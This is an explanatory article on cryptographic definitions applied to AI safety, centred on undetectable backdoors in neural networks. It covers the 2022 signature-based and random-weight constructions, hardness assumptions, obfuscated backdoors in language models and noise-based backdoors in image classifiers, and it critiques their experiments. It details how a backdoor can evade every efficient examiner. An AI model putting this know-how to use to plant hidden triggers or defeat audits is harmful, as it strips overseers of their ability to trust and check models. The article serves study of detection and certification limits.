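# Cryptography-style definitions applied to AI safety: backdoors, watermarks and eliciting latent knowledge

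## What is a cryptographic definition, and why apply one to AI systems?

A cryptographic definition is a precise statement of what it means for a scheme, such as a method of encryption, to be secure. It specifies the attacker's power (what the attacker can see, ask for and compute) and the event that counts as a break. A scheme meets the definition if no attacker with that power can cause a break, except with some small probability. Cryptographers have worked this way since the 1980s. Researchers began applying the method to machine learning in the 2000s, and since 2021 they have applied it to problems in AI safety. These include backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone with access to a model's training inserts and can later trigger), watermarks (hidden signals, in a model or its output, that a key holder can detect) and eliciting latent knowledge (extracting information that a trained model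 represents internally but does not report).

Good definitions are hard to write. In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell list their students' attempts to define secure encryption. One is that no attacker can find the secret key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted satisfies that. Another is that no attacker can recover the whole message, but a scheme could then reveal 90% of an employment contract, including the salary. Hiding every character is better, but the ciphertext (the scrambled message) could still reveal whether the salary is above $100,000. Forbidding any "meaningful" leak fails too, because nobody can list in advance what will be meaningful in every future use. The textbook's final definition is that an attacker can't compute any function of the message from the ciphertext.

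### The indistinguishability game

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a mathematical version of that requirement in 1984, and cryptographers usually present it as a game. The definition applies to public-key encryption, in which a receiver generates two keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decrypting requires the private key. The players are two algorithms, a challenger that runs the scheme honestly and an adversary that tries to break it. *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (Shoup, 1998) describes the moves roughly as follows.

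1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the public key to the adversary.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and hands both to the challenger.
3. The challenger flips a coin in secret, encrypts m₀ on heads or m₁ on tails, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses how the coin fell.

The adversary picks the messages because the definition has to cover every use of the scheme. If an adversary cannot tell apart the encryptions of two messages it chose, say "buy IBM" and "sell IBM", an eavesdropper who knows less about the message will do no better.

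Blind guessing wins half the time. The adversary's advantage is the amount by which its chance of winning exceeds one half. Suppose an adversary answers "tails" in 80% of the games where the coin fell tails, and in 30% of those where it fell heads. It is then right in 80% of the tails games and 70% of the heads games, so it wins 75% of the time, and its advantage is 0.25. (Some authors use the gap between the 80% and the 30% instead. That figure, 0.5, is always exactly double, and nothing of substance depends on the choice.)

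The adversary always wins this game against the original form of RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, because it is deterministic, meaning that the same message always produces the same ciphertext. The adversary encrypts m₀ and m₁ with the public key and checks which result matches the challenger's ciphertext. No deterministic public-key scheme can meet the definition, so modern schemes mix fresh random numbers into each encryption.

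### Efficient adversaries and negligible advantage

An adversary with unlimited computing time could try every possible private key, so the definition covers only efficient adversaries, meaning those whose computation grows at most polynomially with the security parameter n, which sets the size of the keys or of the underlying problem. Doubling n makes an attack that takes n³ steps eight times as long, while it squares the number of steps in an attack that takes 2ⁿ. The definition limits the adversary's computation and lists what it may ask for, but assumes nothing about its strategy. Katz and Lindell insist on this because attempts to predict how attackers will behave have a poor record.

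An adversary can always guess a key correctly by luck, so the definition allows a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. An advantage of 1/n² is not negligible, even though it is only about 0.00006 at n = 128, because an efficient adversary can repeat an attack that works once in n² attempts until it succeeds. An advantage of 2⁻ⁿ is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ at the same n, and no efficient amount of repetition helps. These statements describe what happens as n grows, not how a scheme behaves at a particular size, and a polynomial can itself be enormous. Shoup mentions an encryption scheme from 1991 that runs in polynomial time and has a proof of security, but he estimates that one short message would take up gigabytes once encrypted.

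The game generalises beyond encryption. Take two sources of random objects, P and Q. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm A that outputs 0 or 1, the following gap is negligible:

| Pr[A outputs 1 on a sample from P] − Pr[A outputs 1 on a sample from Q] |

For encryption, P is the set of possible ciphertexts of m₀, with their probabilities, and Q is the same for m₁. The formula also works for objects other than ciphertexts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies it to trained classifiers. Goldwasser is also an author of the 1984 definition.

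### Hardness assumptions and reductions

With very few exceptions, cryptographers cannot prove outright that a scheme meets a definition of this kind, because doing so would settle questions in complexity theory that seem far out of reach. Instead, they rely on a hardness assumption, an unproved but well-tested claim that some problem, such as factoring the product of two large primes, has no efficient solution. They then give a reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve that problem.

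ElGamal encryption illustrates how a reduction works. It uses the set of powers of a fixed number g, each reduced to its remainder after division by a large prime. The receiver picks a secret random exponent x and publishes h = gˣ. To encrypt a message m from this set, the sender picks a fresh random r and sends the pair (gʳ, hʳ·m). The receiver raises gʳ to the power x to get hʳ, then divides hʳ·m by it to recover m. The hardness assumption, called decisional Diffie–Hellman, is that no efficient algorithm given gˣ and gʳ can distinguish gˣʳ from a random element of the set with more than negligible advantage.

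Suppose that some efficient adversary wins the encryption game against ElGamal 75% of the time. Someone who wants to refute the assumption is given gˣ, gʳ and an element T, which is either gˣʳ or random, and plays the challenger. They hand over gˣ as the public key, receive m₀ and m₁, flip a coin to choose one, and return gʳ paired with T times the chosen message. If T is gˣʳ, the pair is a genuine ElGamal ciphertext and the adversary wins 75% of the time. If T is random, T times either message is equally random, so the pair doesn't depend on the coin flip and the adversary wins exactly half the time. The challenger therefore guesses that T is gˣʳ whenever the adversary wins. They make this guess 75% of the time when T is gˣʳ and 50% of the time when T is random, and this gap of 0.25 contradicts the assumption.

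The argument uses the adversary as a black box, without relying on how it works, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. This is the main advantage of a proof over a list of attacks that a scheme has survived.

### Where an attack can land

A harmful attack on a scheme can hit the construction, the assumption or the definition, and the right response differs in each case.

An attack is an attack on the construction when the scheme never met the definition, as with original RSA. The remedy is to find a better scheme and keep the same definition.

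An attack can also target the hardness assumption, or the parameters if the designers chose an n too small for the problem to be hard in practice. A proof by reduction guarantees security only if its assumption holds, and some schemes are insecure without it. For example, the cryptosystem in Cramer and Shoup's *A Practical Public Key Cryptosystem Provably Secure against Adaptive Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (1998) extends ElGamal and relies on the same Diffie–Hellman assumption. Shoup later noted in *Using Hash Functions as a Hedge against Chosen Ciphertext Attack* that its most basic form is insecure if that assumption is false.

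The remaining possibility is that the scheme met its definition and the assumption held, but harm followed anyway. ElGamal is again an example. In the 1984 game, the adversary is an eavesdropper who sees only a public key and a ciphertext. Real attackers can also send messages and watch what the receiver does with them. Anyone who intercepts an ElGamal ciphertext (u, e) of a message m can pick a number a from the same set and form (u, a·e), which is a valid encryption of a·m. If the attacker can get the receiver to decrypt this innocent-looking ciphertext and sees the result, they can divide by a to recover m. ElGamal's security proof is still correct, because it covers a game in which the adversary cannot make such requests.

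The repair was a new game in which the adversary may submit ciphertexts of its choice for decryption, both before and after receiving the challenge, except the challenge itself. An adversary using the trick just described always wins this game against ElGamal. Shoup's *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security* dates the original definition to 1984, a version that allows decryption requests only before the challenge to 1990, and the full version to 1991. *Relations among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) then compared the main definitions in pairs. For each pair, it proved either that meeting one guarantees meeting the other or that some scheme meets the first but not the second, provided that any scheme meets the first at all.

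In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an attacker can recover a secret message by learning a single bit from each request to the receiver. For some years before that, practitioners could regard chosen-ciphertext attacks as a theoretical worry, since few receivers will decrypt messages for a stranger. Bleichenbacher attacked SSL 3.0, the protocol that then protected web connections. A server would decrypt an incoming ciphertext, check whether the result had the right format, and send back an error message if it did not. The attacker multiplies the intercepted ciphertext by chosen factors and submits the results. Each acceptance reveals that a known multiple of the secret message lies within a known range, and with enough acceptances only one possible message remains. In his experiments, which simulated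 the server's replies, the attack needed between 300,000 and 2 million requests.

Bleichenbacher's attack doesn't quite fit the usual account of definitions improving under attack. The message format he exploited had no security proof, so strictly speaking he broke a construction rather than a definition. Theorists had already anticipated the danger, and the stronger definition was seven years old by then. The attack changed practice. Shoup reports that the RSA standard was quickly moving to a different format, which had at least a heuristic argument for security under the stronger definition.

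Definitions can also omit something physical. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes that had valid security proofs, but when engineers put them on smart cards, attackers worked out the key from fluctuations in the card's power consumption. The definition had assumed that the adversary couldn't measure power. It was clear what had gone wrong, and one could then refine the definition or shield the card.

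### The machine-learning terms

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into categories. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank's classifier that takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan, and returns "approve" or "refuse". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, such as outputting 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Large networks have billions of weights, which determine what the network does.

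Engineers set the weights by training. They start with random weights and measure how wrong the outputs are on example data, a quantity called the loss. Gradient descent then calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, with a single weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 3, the network outputs 1, and the squared error is 4. One step might raise the weight to 1.3, so that the output is 2.6 and the error 0.16. Training repeats this over many examples.

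A classifier can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of a loan amount, so that the classifier returns the wrong answer. Adversarial examples occur even in networks that nobody has tampered with.

A language model is a neural network for producing text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic operation as a map from the text so far to a probability for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in its vocabulary. After "The cat sat on the", the model might assign 0.6 to "mat", 0.3 to "floor" and 0.1 to "roof". A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This process, called sampling, can produce different texts from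 the same prompt.

A training procedure, run with fresh random numbers, can produce a range of possible models with different probabilities, and a language model can produce a range of possible texts. A question such as whether someone has tampered with a model then has the same form as the encryption game, in which an examiner receives an object from one of two sources and has to guess which.

### Why import the method

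Cryptographic definitions are easiest to apply to AI systems when a break is a clearly defined event. In the encryption game, the adversary either guesses the coin or does not. Much of what people want from AI systems is vaguer. Villa and colleagues, who set out security games for AI systems in general, concede that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically for a general-purpose system. They leave a slot in the game for a yes-or-no test of whether an output is acceptable, which somebody still has to supply. A hidden backdoor suits the method well, because the claim that an examiner cannot tell whether a model has one is already a statement about a guessing game.

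By 2022 researchers had published many ways to plant backdoors in machine-learning models and many ways to find them, but they used the word "undetectable" loosely. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, for instance, claimed in 2021 that their hand-built backdoors left no artifacts, on the grounds that existing defences missed them. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that without formal definitions and proofs, this kind of work can turn into "cat-and-mouse games", in which one group announces a new detector and another announces a backdoor that evades it. In 1998 Shoup had described a similar cycle in encryption, in which designers added padding until they felt good about a system, deployed it, waited for somebody to break it, and added more. Evading today's detectors is weak evidence that a backdoor will evade next year's, so it helps to have a definition that covers every efficient detector, including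 those nobody has written yet.

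## What does it mean for a backdoor to be undetectable?

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on applications that Snoogle never saw and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a way to change the decision on any application by altering a few bits of it, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that guarantees approval. Accuracy tests miss this because applications with exactly the right digits almost never turn up by chance. The bank could try cleverer tests or read the weights, but we need an exact definition of "undetectable" to say whether either could work.

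### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The 2022 definition involves three algorithms, all of which run in polynomial time. Train is the honest procedure, the one the bank believes it is paying for. It draws labelled examples from some source of data and returns a classifier h. Backdoor is Snoogle's replacement. It draws examples from the same source and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret, the backdoor key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′. If the two classes are +1 and −1, Backdoor and Activate form a backdoor when

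- x′ is close to x, meaning that the distance between them is at most a fixed number γ, and
- h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), so the decision flips.

Both conditions must hold for every x in some specified set of inputs, ideally all inputs. Distance can mean the number of entries that differ or the ordinary geometric distance. For models that return a score between −1 and 1, Activate also receives a target of −1 or +1 and must bring the score within a small β of that target, so Snoogle can choose between approval and refusal.

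Nothing so far requires secrecy, so a classifier that openly flips its decision whenever the amount ends in 37 cents would qualify. To define secrecy, Goldwasser and colleagues compare the probability distribution over classifiers that Train produces with the one that Backdoor produces. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every source of data, the two distributions are computationally indistinguishable. This is the encryption game again, except that an examiner has to guess whether a classifier came from Train or from Backdoor.

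Definitions of undetectability differ in what the examiner can access. Under black-box undetectability, the examiner can only submit polynomially many inputs and see the outputs. Under white-box undetectability, the examiner gets a complete description of the classifier, including every weight and connection. Much of the literature uses these two terms for the attacker's access, but here they describe the examiner's, and the attacker always controls the training. The paper also defines a weaker version in which the examiner sees only averages, such as overall accuracy, but does not develop it further.

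Because an examiner can measure accuracy, a classifier from Backdoor must be as accurate as one from Train, up to differences too small for an efficient test to detect. Backdoored inputs must be extremely rare in the data, or random sampling would find them. Undetectability is also relative to Train, so a backdoor that is undetectable with one training procedure may be detectable with another. If Train already produces fragile classifiers, fragility alone won't reveal the backdoor. The definition also doesn't require that the key let Snoogle do anything that other people can't.

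### Non-replicability

Snoogle could also lose business, because its customers see their own applications before and after cleaning, and some might work out how to do the cleaning themselves. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing such examples doesn't help anyone do this.

It would be too strong to require that nobody without the key can find two close inputs that h̃ classifies differently, because h̃ may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find. Goldwasser and colleagues instead compare two situations. In the "real" one, the attacker has the full description of h̃ and can submit inputs of its choice to Activate, using each answer to pick the next. In the "ideal" one, the attacker has only the description of h̃. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker in the real situation, some efficient attacker in the ideal one succeeds at most negligibly less often.

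The definition also has to rule out a trivial win. An attacker could submit x₁, receive the backdoored x̃₁, pick another input very close to x̃₁, and present that input and x̃₁ as a new pair. The altered input in the pair must therefore differ from every answer the attacker has received. The ban on decrypting the challenge serves the same purpose in the chosen-ciphertext game.

### Backdoors from digital signatures

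The first construction relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme generates a private signing key, which its holder can use to sign any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check a signature. In the security game, the adversary has the verification key and can request signatures on as many messages as it likes. It wins if it produces a valid message-signature pair that it was not given. The scheme is secure if the adversary's chance of winning is negligible.

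Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the idea with a simpler device, a checksum. The classifier contains a secret string of n bits and compares it with n yes-or-no facts about the input. For any given input, the chance that all n match is 2⁻ⁿ over the random choice of the string, so an accidental match is very unlikely. Yet someone who knows the string can make any input match with a small change, to at most n of its entries. However, anyone who reads the classifier finds the string, and enough backdoored examples would also reveal it.

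A signature removes this difficulty because checking one requires no secret. The backdoored classifier treats part of its input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns whatever decision the signed part specifies. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original classifier. The backdoor key is the signing key, and the classifier contains only the public verification key.

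The input needs room for the signature. If the signature is n bits long, an altered input differs from the original in at most n + 1 entries. A loan form with four or five fields would have little room for a signature of several hundred bits. A 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 entries, and a 512-bit signature would change at most 513 of them, about 0.3%.

Black-box undetectability follows from the security of the signature scheme by a short reduction. The original and backdoored classifiers agree on every input that does not contain a valid signature. Suppose an examiner can only submit inputs, and it outputs 1 on backdoored classifiers 25 percentage points more often than on original ones. In at least a quarter of its runs on the original classifier, it must submit some input with a valid signature, since otherwise both classifiers would give it identical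 answers. A forger who has only the verification key can then run this examiner, answer its queries, and check each query for a valid signature. The forger succeeds at least a quarter of the time, which contradicts the security of the signature scheme.

The argument proves more than the definition requires. Even someone who reads the full code of the backdoored classifier cannot efficiently find any input on which it differs from the original, because the code reveals nothing beyond the verification key, which the forger in the signature game already has.

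Non-replicability follows from the same property. Every cleaned application is a signed message, so producing a new one means forging a signature after seeing many others, which the signature game already covers. To match the definition, the proof builds an attacker for the ideal situation. This attacker generates a pair of keys, replaces the classifier's verification key with its own, and runs the real attacker, answering its calls to Activate. The real attacker cannot forge signatures under the new key, so if it finds two close inputs that are classified differently, they must be an ordinary adversarial example, which also works on Snoogle's classifier.

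All this requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can invert on random inputs, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Cryptographers proved by 1990 that if any one-way function exists, so do secure digital signatures. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption. Under this assumption, for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Snoogle does not need the training data, since it can add the backdoor to a finished classifier. If the bank had an efficient way to catch every such backdoor by testing inputs, secure digital signatures could not exist.

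The bank can do better by reading the weights. Honest training would essentially never produce a network that also verifies signatures, so an examiner who finds this machinery can conclude that the model is backdoored and almost always be right. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the machinery in their main construction. They do show that a four-layer network can check signatures from one lattice-based scheme. Such a network would add little to a large model and might look more natural, but they could not prove that examiners would miss it.

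Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but its code reveals as little as possible about how. They judged that the standard form does not guarantee enough to solve the problem. An obfuscated program would also be conspicuous, because it looks nothing like the output of ordinary training. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Kalavasis and others did use obfuscation to achieve white-box undetectability, but for networks whose clean versions also contain obfuscated code.

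### Hiding the backdoor in the random numbers

To defeat an examiner who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues leave the training procedure alone and change only the random numbers that go into it. They do this for networks whose first layer consists of random weights that training never adjusts. One such method, random Fourier features, dates from 2007. Each unit in the first layer has a vector g of random weights and a random number b between 0 and 1, and computes

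φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where ⟨g, x⟩ means multiplying each entry of x by the matching entry of g and adding up the results. Training sets only the second layer, which adds up the φ values with suitable weights. The sign of the total is the decision.

The honest procedure draws each entry of g from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The backdoored procedure uses a secret vector s and draws each g from a different distribution, in which ⟨g, s⟩ is always extremely close to a whole number plus one half. The key is s, and Activate adds s to the input.

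Suppose ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1 for some unit, so that φ is cos(0.2π), or about 0.81. If ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.5, adding s changes 0.1 to 3.6, and φ becomes about −0.81. The 3 has no effect because the cosine repeats, and the extra half reverses the sign. This happens in every unit, so the total changes sign whatever weights the second layer has. The reversal is only approximate because ⟨g, s⟩ is not exactly a whole number plus one half, so the proof assumes that the totals after training are at least a small distance from zero.

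The undetectability proof is again a reduction. Suppose someone wants to know whether a batch of vectors came from the normal distribution or the altered one. They use the vectors as first-layer weights, train the second layer honestly on the data, and hand the network to the examiner. If the examiner can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, the examiner's verdict shows which distribution the vectors came from. The second layer reveals nothing extra, because the trainer never uses s when setting it. For the same reason, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the examiner also sees the training data and the random weights the trainer claims to have drawn.

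Even if the bank required a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, Snoogle could therefore truthfully provide one and still deliver a backdoored classifier. To prevent this, the bank would also have to check where the random numbers came from or supply them itself.

### Continuous Learning With Errors

Detecting the backdoor now depends on recognising the altered vectors. Since ⟨g, s⟩ is always near a whole number plus one half, the vectors lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to s, a distribution researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knew s would see the layers immediately. Projected onto almost any other direction, the vectors look like an ordinary bell curve, and in hundreds of dimensions there are too many directions to try.

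*Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) introduced the formal version of the problem, called Continuous Learning With Errors. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random vector of d normally distributed entries and z is a number between 0 and 1. Either every z is completely random, or every z is the fractional part of γ⟨y, s⟩ + e, where s is a secret direction, γ is a scaling factor (unrelated to the distance γ above) of at least 2√d, and e is a small random error. The solver has to decide which. If the whole-number part were known and there were no error, d pairs would be enough to find s by solving linear equations. Keeping only the vectors y for which z is close to one half gives the pancake distribution.

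The evidence that Continuous Learning With Errors is hard comes from lattices. A lattice is the set of all points reachable by adding whole-number multiples of some fixed vectors, like the corners of an endless grid that may be skewed and have hundreds of dimensions. Many different sets of vectors generate the same lattice, and given a set of long ones, it seems very hard to find short ones, or even to estimate the length of the shortest. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for Continuous Learning With Errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate versions of these problems on every lattice, including the hardest. This is a strong kind of evidence, since random instances of a problem can be easy even when its worst cases are hard. Because the resulting algorithm is quantum, the argument must assume that the lattice problems are hard for quantum computers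 too.

A second argument that this backdoor is hard to find uses ordinary Learning With Errors, a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005 in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*. The solver must recover a secret vector from many linear equations in remainder arithmetic, each slightly wrong. Several encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers rely on this being hard. Gupte and colleagues proved in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) that the continuous version is at least as hard, so an auditor who could reliably find the backdoor would also have a way to attack those schemes.

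The key doesn't have to change the whole input. Goldwasser and colleagues hide the layers in a small random subset of the entries and fill in the rest with ordinary normally distributed values. The key could then change only 100 entries out of a million. But the proof would depend on the hardness of a problem in 100 dimensions, so for an input of a given size, a less conspicuous change gives less security.

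### Sparse PCA

The other white-box construction uses ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network answers +1 if the average output of its random first layer exceeds a threshold. In the backdoored version, the random weights vary slightly more than they should along one secret direction, which has only k nonzero entries. Activate pushes the input in that direction. This makes the units' totals more spread out, and because negative totals become 0, the average output rises (it is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the totals). The backdoor can only change answers to +1, which is enough for Snoogle because it sells approvals.

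The matching detection problem is sparse principal component analysis (Sparse PCA). The solver receives n random vectors with d entries each. It must decide whether all the entries are independent standard normal numbers or the vectors have variance 1 + θ, instead of 1, along one unknown direction with k nonzero entries.

How hard this is depends on θ. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) reports that the best known efficient methods need θ to be about k/√n or larger, at least when k is no more than about √n. With unlimited computing time, about √(k·log d / n) is enough. For a million vectors with a million entries each and k = 100, these thresholds are 0.1 and 0.04, ignoring constant factors. When θ is between the two, the extra variance is detectable in principle, but nobody knows how to find it efficiently.

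The belief that no efficient method exists rests on the planted clique conjecture. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among N people are friends, the largest group who are all friends with one another will have about 2·log₂N members, or 40 for a million people. If someone then secretly picks K people and makes them all friends, the conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect the change when K is much smaller than √N. For a million people √N is 1,000, so a planted group of 100 would go undetected even though it is far larger than chance would produce. Berthet and Rigollet first used the conjecture to derive the hardness of a version of Sparse PCA, in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013). Brennan and Bresler later showed that the standard version is hard up to the limits of the known algorithms. Many families of algorithms have failed on planted cliques, but there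 is no counterpart to the lattice result, in which breaking random instances would break every instance.

This construction is much weaker than the other. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof and say they made no effort to optimise it. They state the result for a fixed θ, with k growing more slowly than √d. Since k/√n then shrinks as the network grows, existing methods would eventually find the pattern, so θ has to shrink as well. Their analysis also requires a push of length greater than 1/θ on inputs of length 1. At θ = 0.1, the altered input may differ from the original in only 100 entries, but it has moved by more than ten times the original's length. A push of length 10 in the secret direction raises the average output from 0.4 to about 4.2, while the same push in almost any other direction raises it to about 4.0, so knowing the key makes little difference.

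*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), which extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers, also has a weaker guarantee. It assumes only that an examiner's advantage on Sparse PCA shrinks towards zero, whereas the 2022 definition requires the advantage to be negligible.

### Why one example gives the key away

Both white-box backdoors are easy to copy. In the cosine network, Activate adds the same vector s to every input, so a customer can recover the key by subtracting the original application from the cleaned one, then offer the same service to others. In the ReLU network, the difference is a multiple of the secret direction, which works just as well as a key. By contrast, a customer of the signature-based service could not clean a new application even after collecting a thousand cleaned ones. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether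 a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

### What this implies for certifying robustness

Suppose a training procedure produces classifiers with no adversarial examples within distance γ. If a malicious trainer has an undetectable backdoor for this procedure that works on every input, it can produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell that classifier from a robust one.

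Undetectability limits certifiers, which are efficient tests that should pass robust classifiers and fail others. If a certifier passes 99% of the classifiers from the ideal procedure, it also wrongly passes 99% of Snoogle's backdoored ones, give or take a negligible amount. If it fails all of Snoogle's, it also fails practically all the robust ones.

How much this rules out depends on the certifier's access. The signature-based backdoor exists for every training procedure, so the result holds in full for certifiers that only submit inputs. Because that backdoor is non-replicable, nobody without the key could find an adversarial example in such a classifier, even after seeing other examples. A certifier that reads the weights could notice the signature check, so Snoogle would need a white-box backdoor to fool it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the backdoor in the cosine network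 still works when the second layer is trained with methods designed to certify robustness.

However, the cosine network is not a convincing example of a robust classifier. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the key holder at finding adversarial examples for it. The same search must also succeed on clean cosine networks, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor, so these networks were never robust at that distance. For certifiers that read the weights, the 2022 paper shows that the corollary would apply to a robust procedure with a white-box undetectable backdoor, but it does not provide one.

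## Do the undetectability proofs apply to networks that people actually train?

The 2022 definition compares a backdoored classifier with what the honest training procedure would have produced, so in principle it applies to any network. But the white-box proofs cover only networks whose first layer consists of random weights that training never adjusts, and they rely on knowing the exact distribution of those weights.

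Ordinary training changes every weight. The final weights depend on the data, the starting weights and the order of the examples, and nobody has a formula for the probability of each possible result. The reference distribution, meaning the set of clean models with their probabilities, is therefore unknown. For a single finished model on a public repository such as Hugging Face, it isn't even clear what the reference distribution should be, since the model is one fixed list of numbers.

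Four papers published since 2024 address this problem. Three use a reference distribution that makes a proof possible, and the fourth keeps ordinary training but offers a conjecture instead of a proof. None proves that a backdoored network is indistinguishable from one produced by ordinary end-to-end training.

### Obfuscating the clean networks too

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024), the earliest of the four, covers a broad class of networks, including language models. The method converts a network into a Boolean circuit (a program made of AND, OR and NOT gates), adds the backdoor with cryptographic tools, and converts the result back into a network. It hides the backdoor from someone who reads the weights by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that no efficient examiner can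 tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same size and give the same output on every input.

The guarantee holds only when both programs are obfuscated. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honestly produced models in the 2024 result must therefore contain obfuscated circuits. In the bank example, Snoogle and the bank would have to agree beforehand that an honest classifier would be obfuscated. A bank that expected an ordinary network would have good reason to reject an obfuscated one, whether or not it had a backdoor.

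Cryptographers believe this kind of obfuscation exists under well-founded assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the known constructions as far from practical. The 2024 result is best read as evidence that white-box undetectability is possible in principle for complicated models.

### Adding noise to a pre-trained network

Choudhary and colleagues build a reference distribution around a trained image classifier. They sample from it by adding a little independent, normally distributed noise to some of the weights in the classifier's last layers. The backdoored classifier has the same kind of noise plus extra variation along a secret direction with few nonzero entries.

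An examiner who has a copy of the original classifier can subtract its weights and rescale what is left. The remaining vectors are either pure noise or noise with extra variance in one hidden sparse direction, and telling these apart is the Sparse PCA problem. The proof therefore covers this examiner, who can see that someone has changed the weights but not whether the change is harmless.

The argument also needs the noisy classifier to count as clean. Choudhary and colleagues call a classifier clean if it does its intended task and has no planted trigger, or if it gives the same answer as a clean classifier on every input. Suppose the original gives an image a score of 7 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". Noise that moves each score by less than 1.5 cannot change the answer. If the gap between scores is large enough compared with the noise on nearly all inputs, the noisy classifier almost always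 agrees with the original. A sound detector would have to pass the noisy classifier. No efficient detector can distinguish it from the backdoored version, so an efficient detector must either pass the backdoored version too or raise false alarms about harmless models.

The assumption about comfortable gaps concerns ordinary inputs, but a backdoor acts on inputs that ordinary data almost never includes. Agreement on ordinary data, which ranged from 97.17% to 99.97% of samples in the experiments, is therefore only partial evidence that the noisy classifier is clean. A more direct test applied the triggers designed for the backdoored classifiers to the noisy and original classifiers, and their average success rates on the two were within 0.8 percentage points of each other.

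The experiments tested three types of network (a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer) on each of three image collections (everyday objects, house numbers and traffic signs). On everyday objects, the backdoored classifiers assigned between 93.5% and 99.6% of triggered images to the attacker's chosen class. On traffic signs, they did so for between 60.8% and 75.0% of triggered images.

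Choudhary and colleagues then ran three published detectors on ten backdoored and ten noisy classifiers per configuration. They measured a detector's advantage as the gap between the shares of backdoored and noisy models it flagged. The mean advantage was 0.12 overall, with 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. With so few models, chance alone produces gaps of this size. The paper takes the absolute value of each gap, so a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would show an average gap of about 0.16.

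However, none of the three detectors worked well on any of the networks. FeatureRE flagged every convolutional network in two configurations, clean or not, and never flagged a ResNet or a transformer. UNICORN sometimes did better, flagging 90% of backdoored and 40% of noisy ResNets on house numbers. Formal definitions were supposed to replace evidence like the failure of three detectors, and Choudhary and colleagues themselves present these results as an illustration of their theorem.

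The theorem probably does not cover the networks in the experiments. Let θ be the extra variance along the secret direction, in units of the noise variance. The proof requires θ to be well below k·√(log d / t), where d is the length of each weight vector, k is the number of nonzero entries in the secret direction, and t is the number of altered vectors. For ResNet-18 on images of everyday objects, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so the limit is about 17. The ratios the paper reports for ResNet-18 imply that θ is at least 9,200.

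Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ/k is compatible with the condition as d goes to infinity, because θ/k did not increase with the size of the network. This is correct, since log d grows without bound. But with ten altered vectors, d would need more than 700,000 digits before the θ/k they used met the condition.

At θ = 9,200, an examiner who has the original weights and knows the noise level could detect the secret direction by adding up the squares of the rescaled entries in the ten altered vectors. Under pure noise, the 5,120 squares would total about 5,120, give or take 100. The secret direction would add roughly 92,000.

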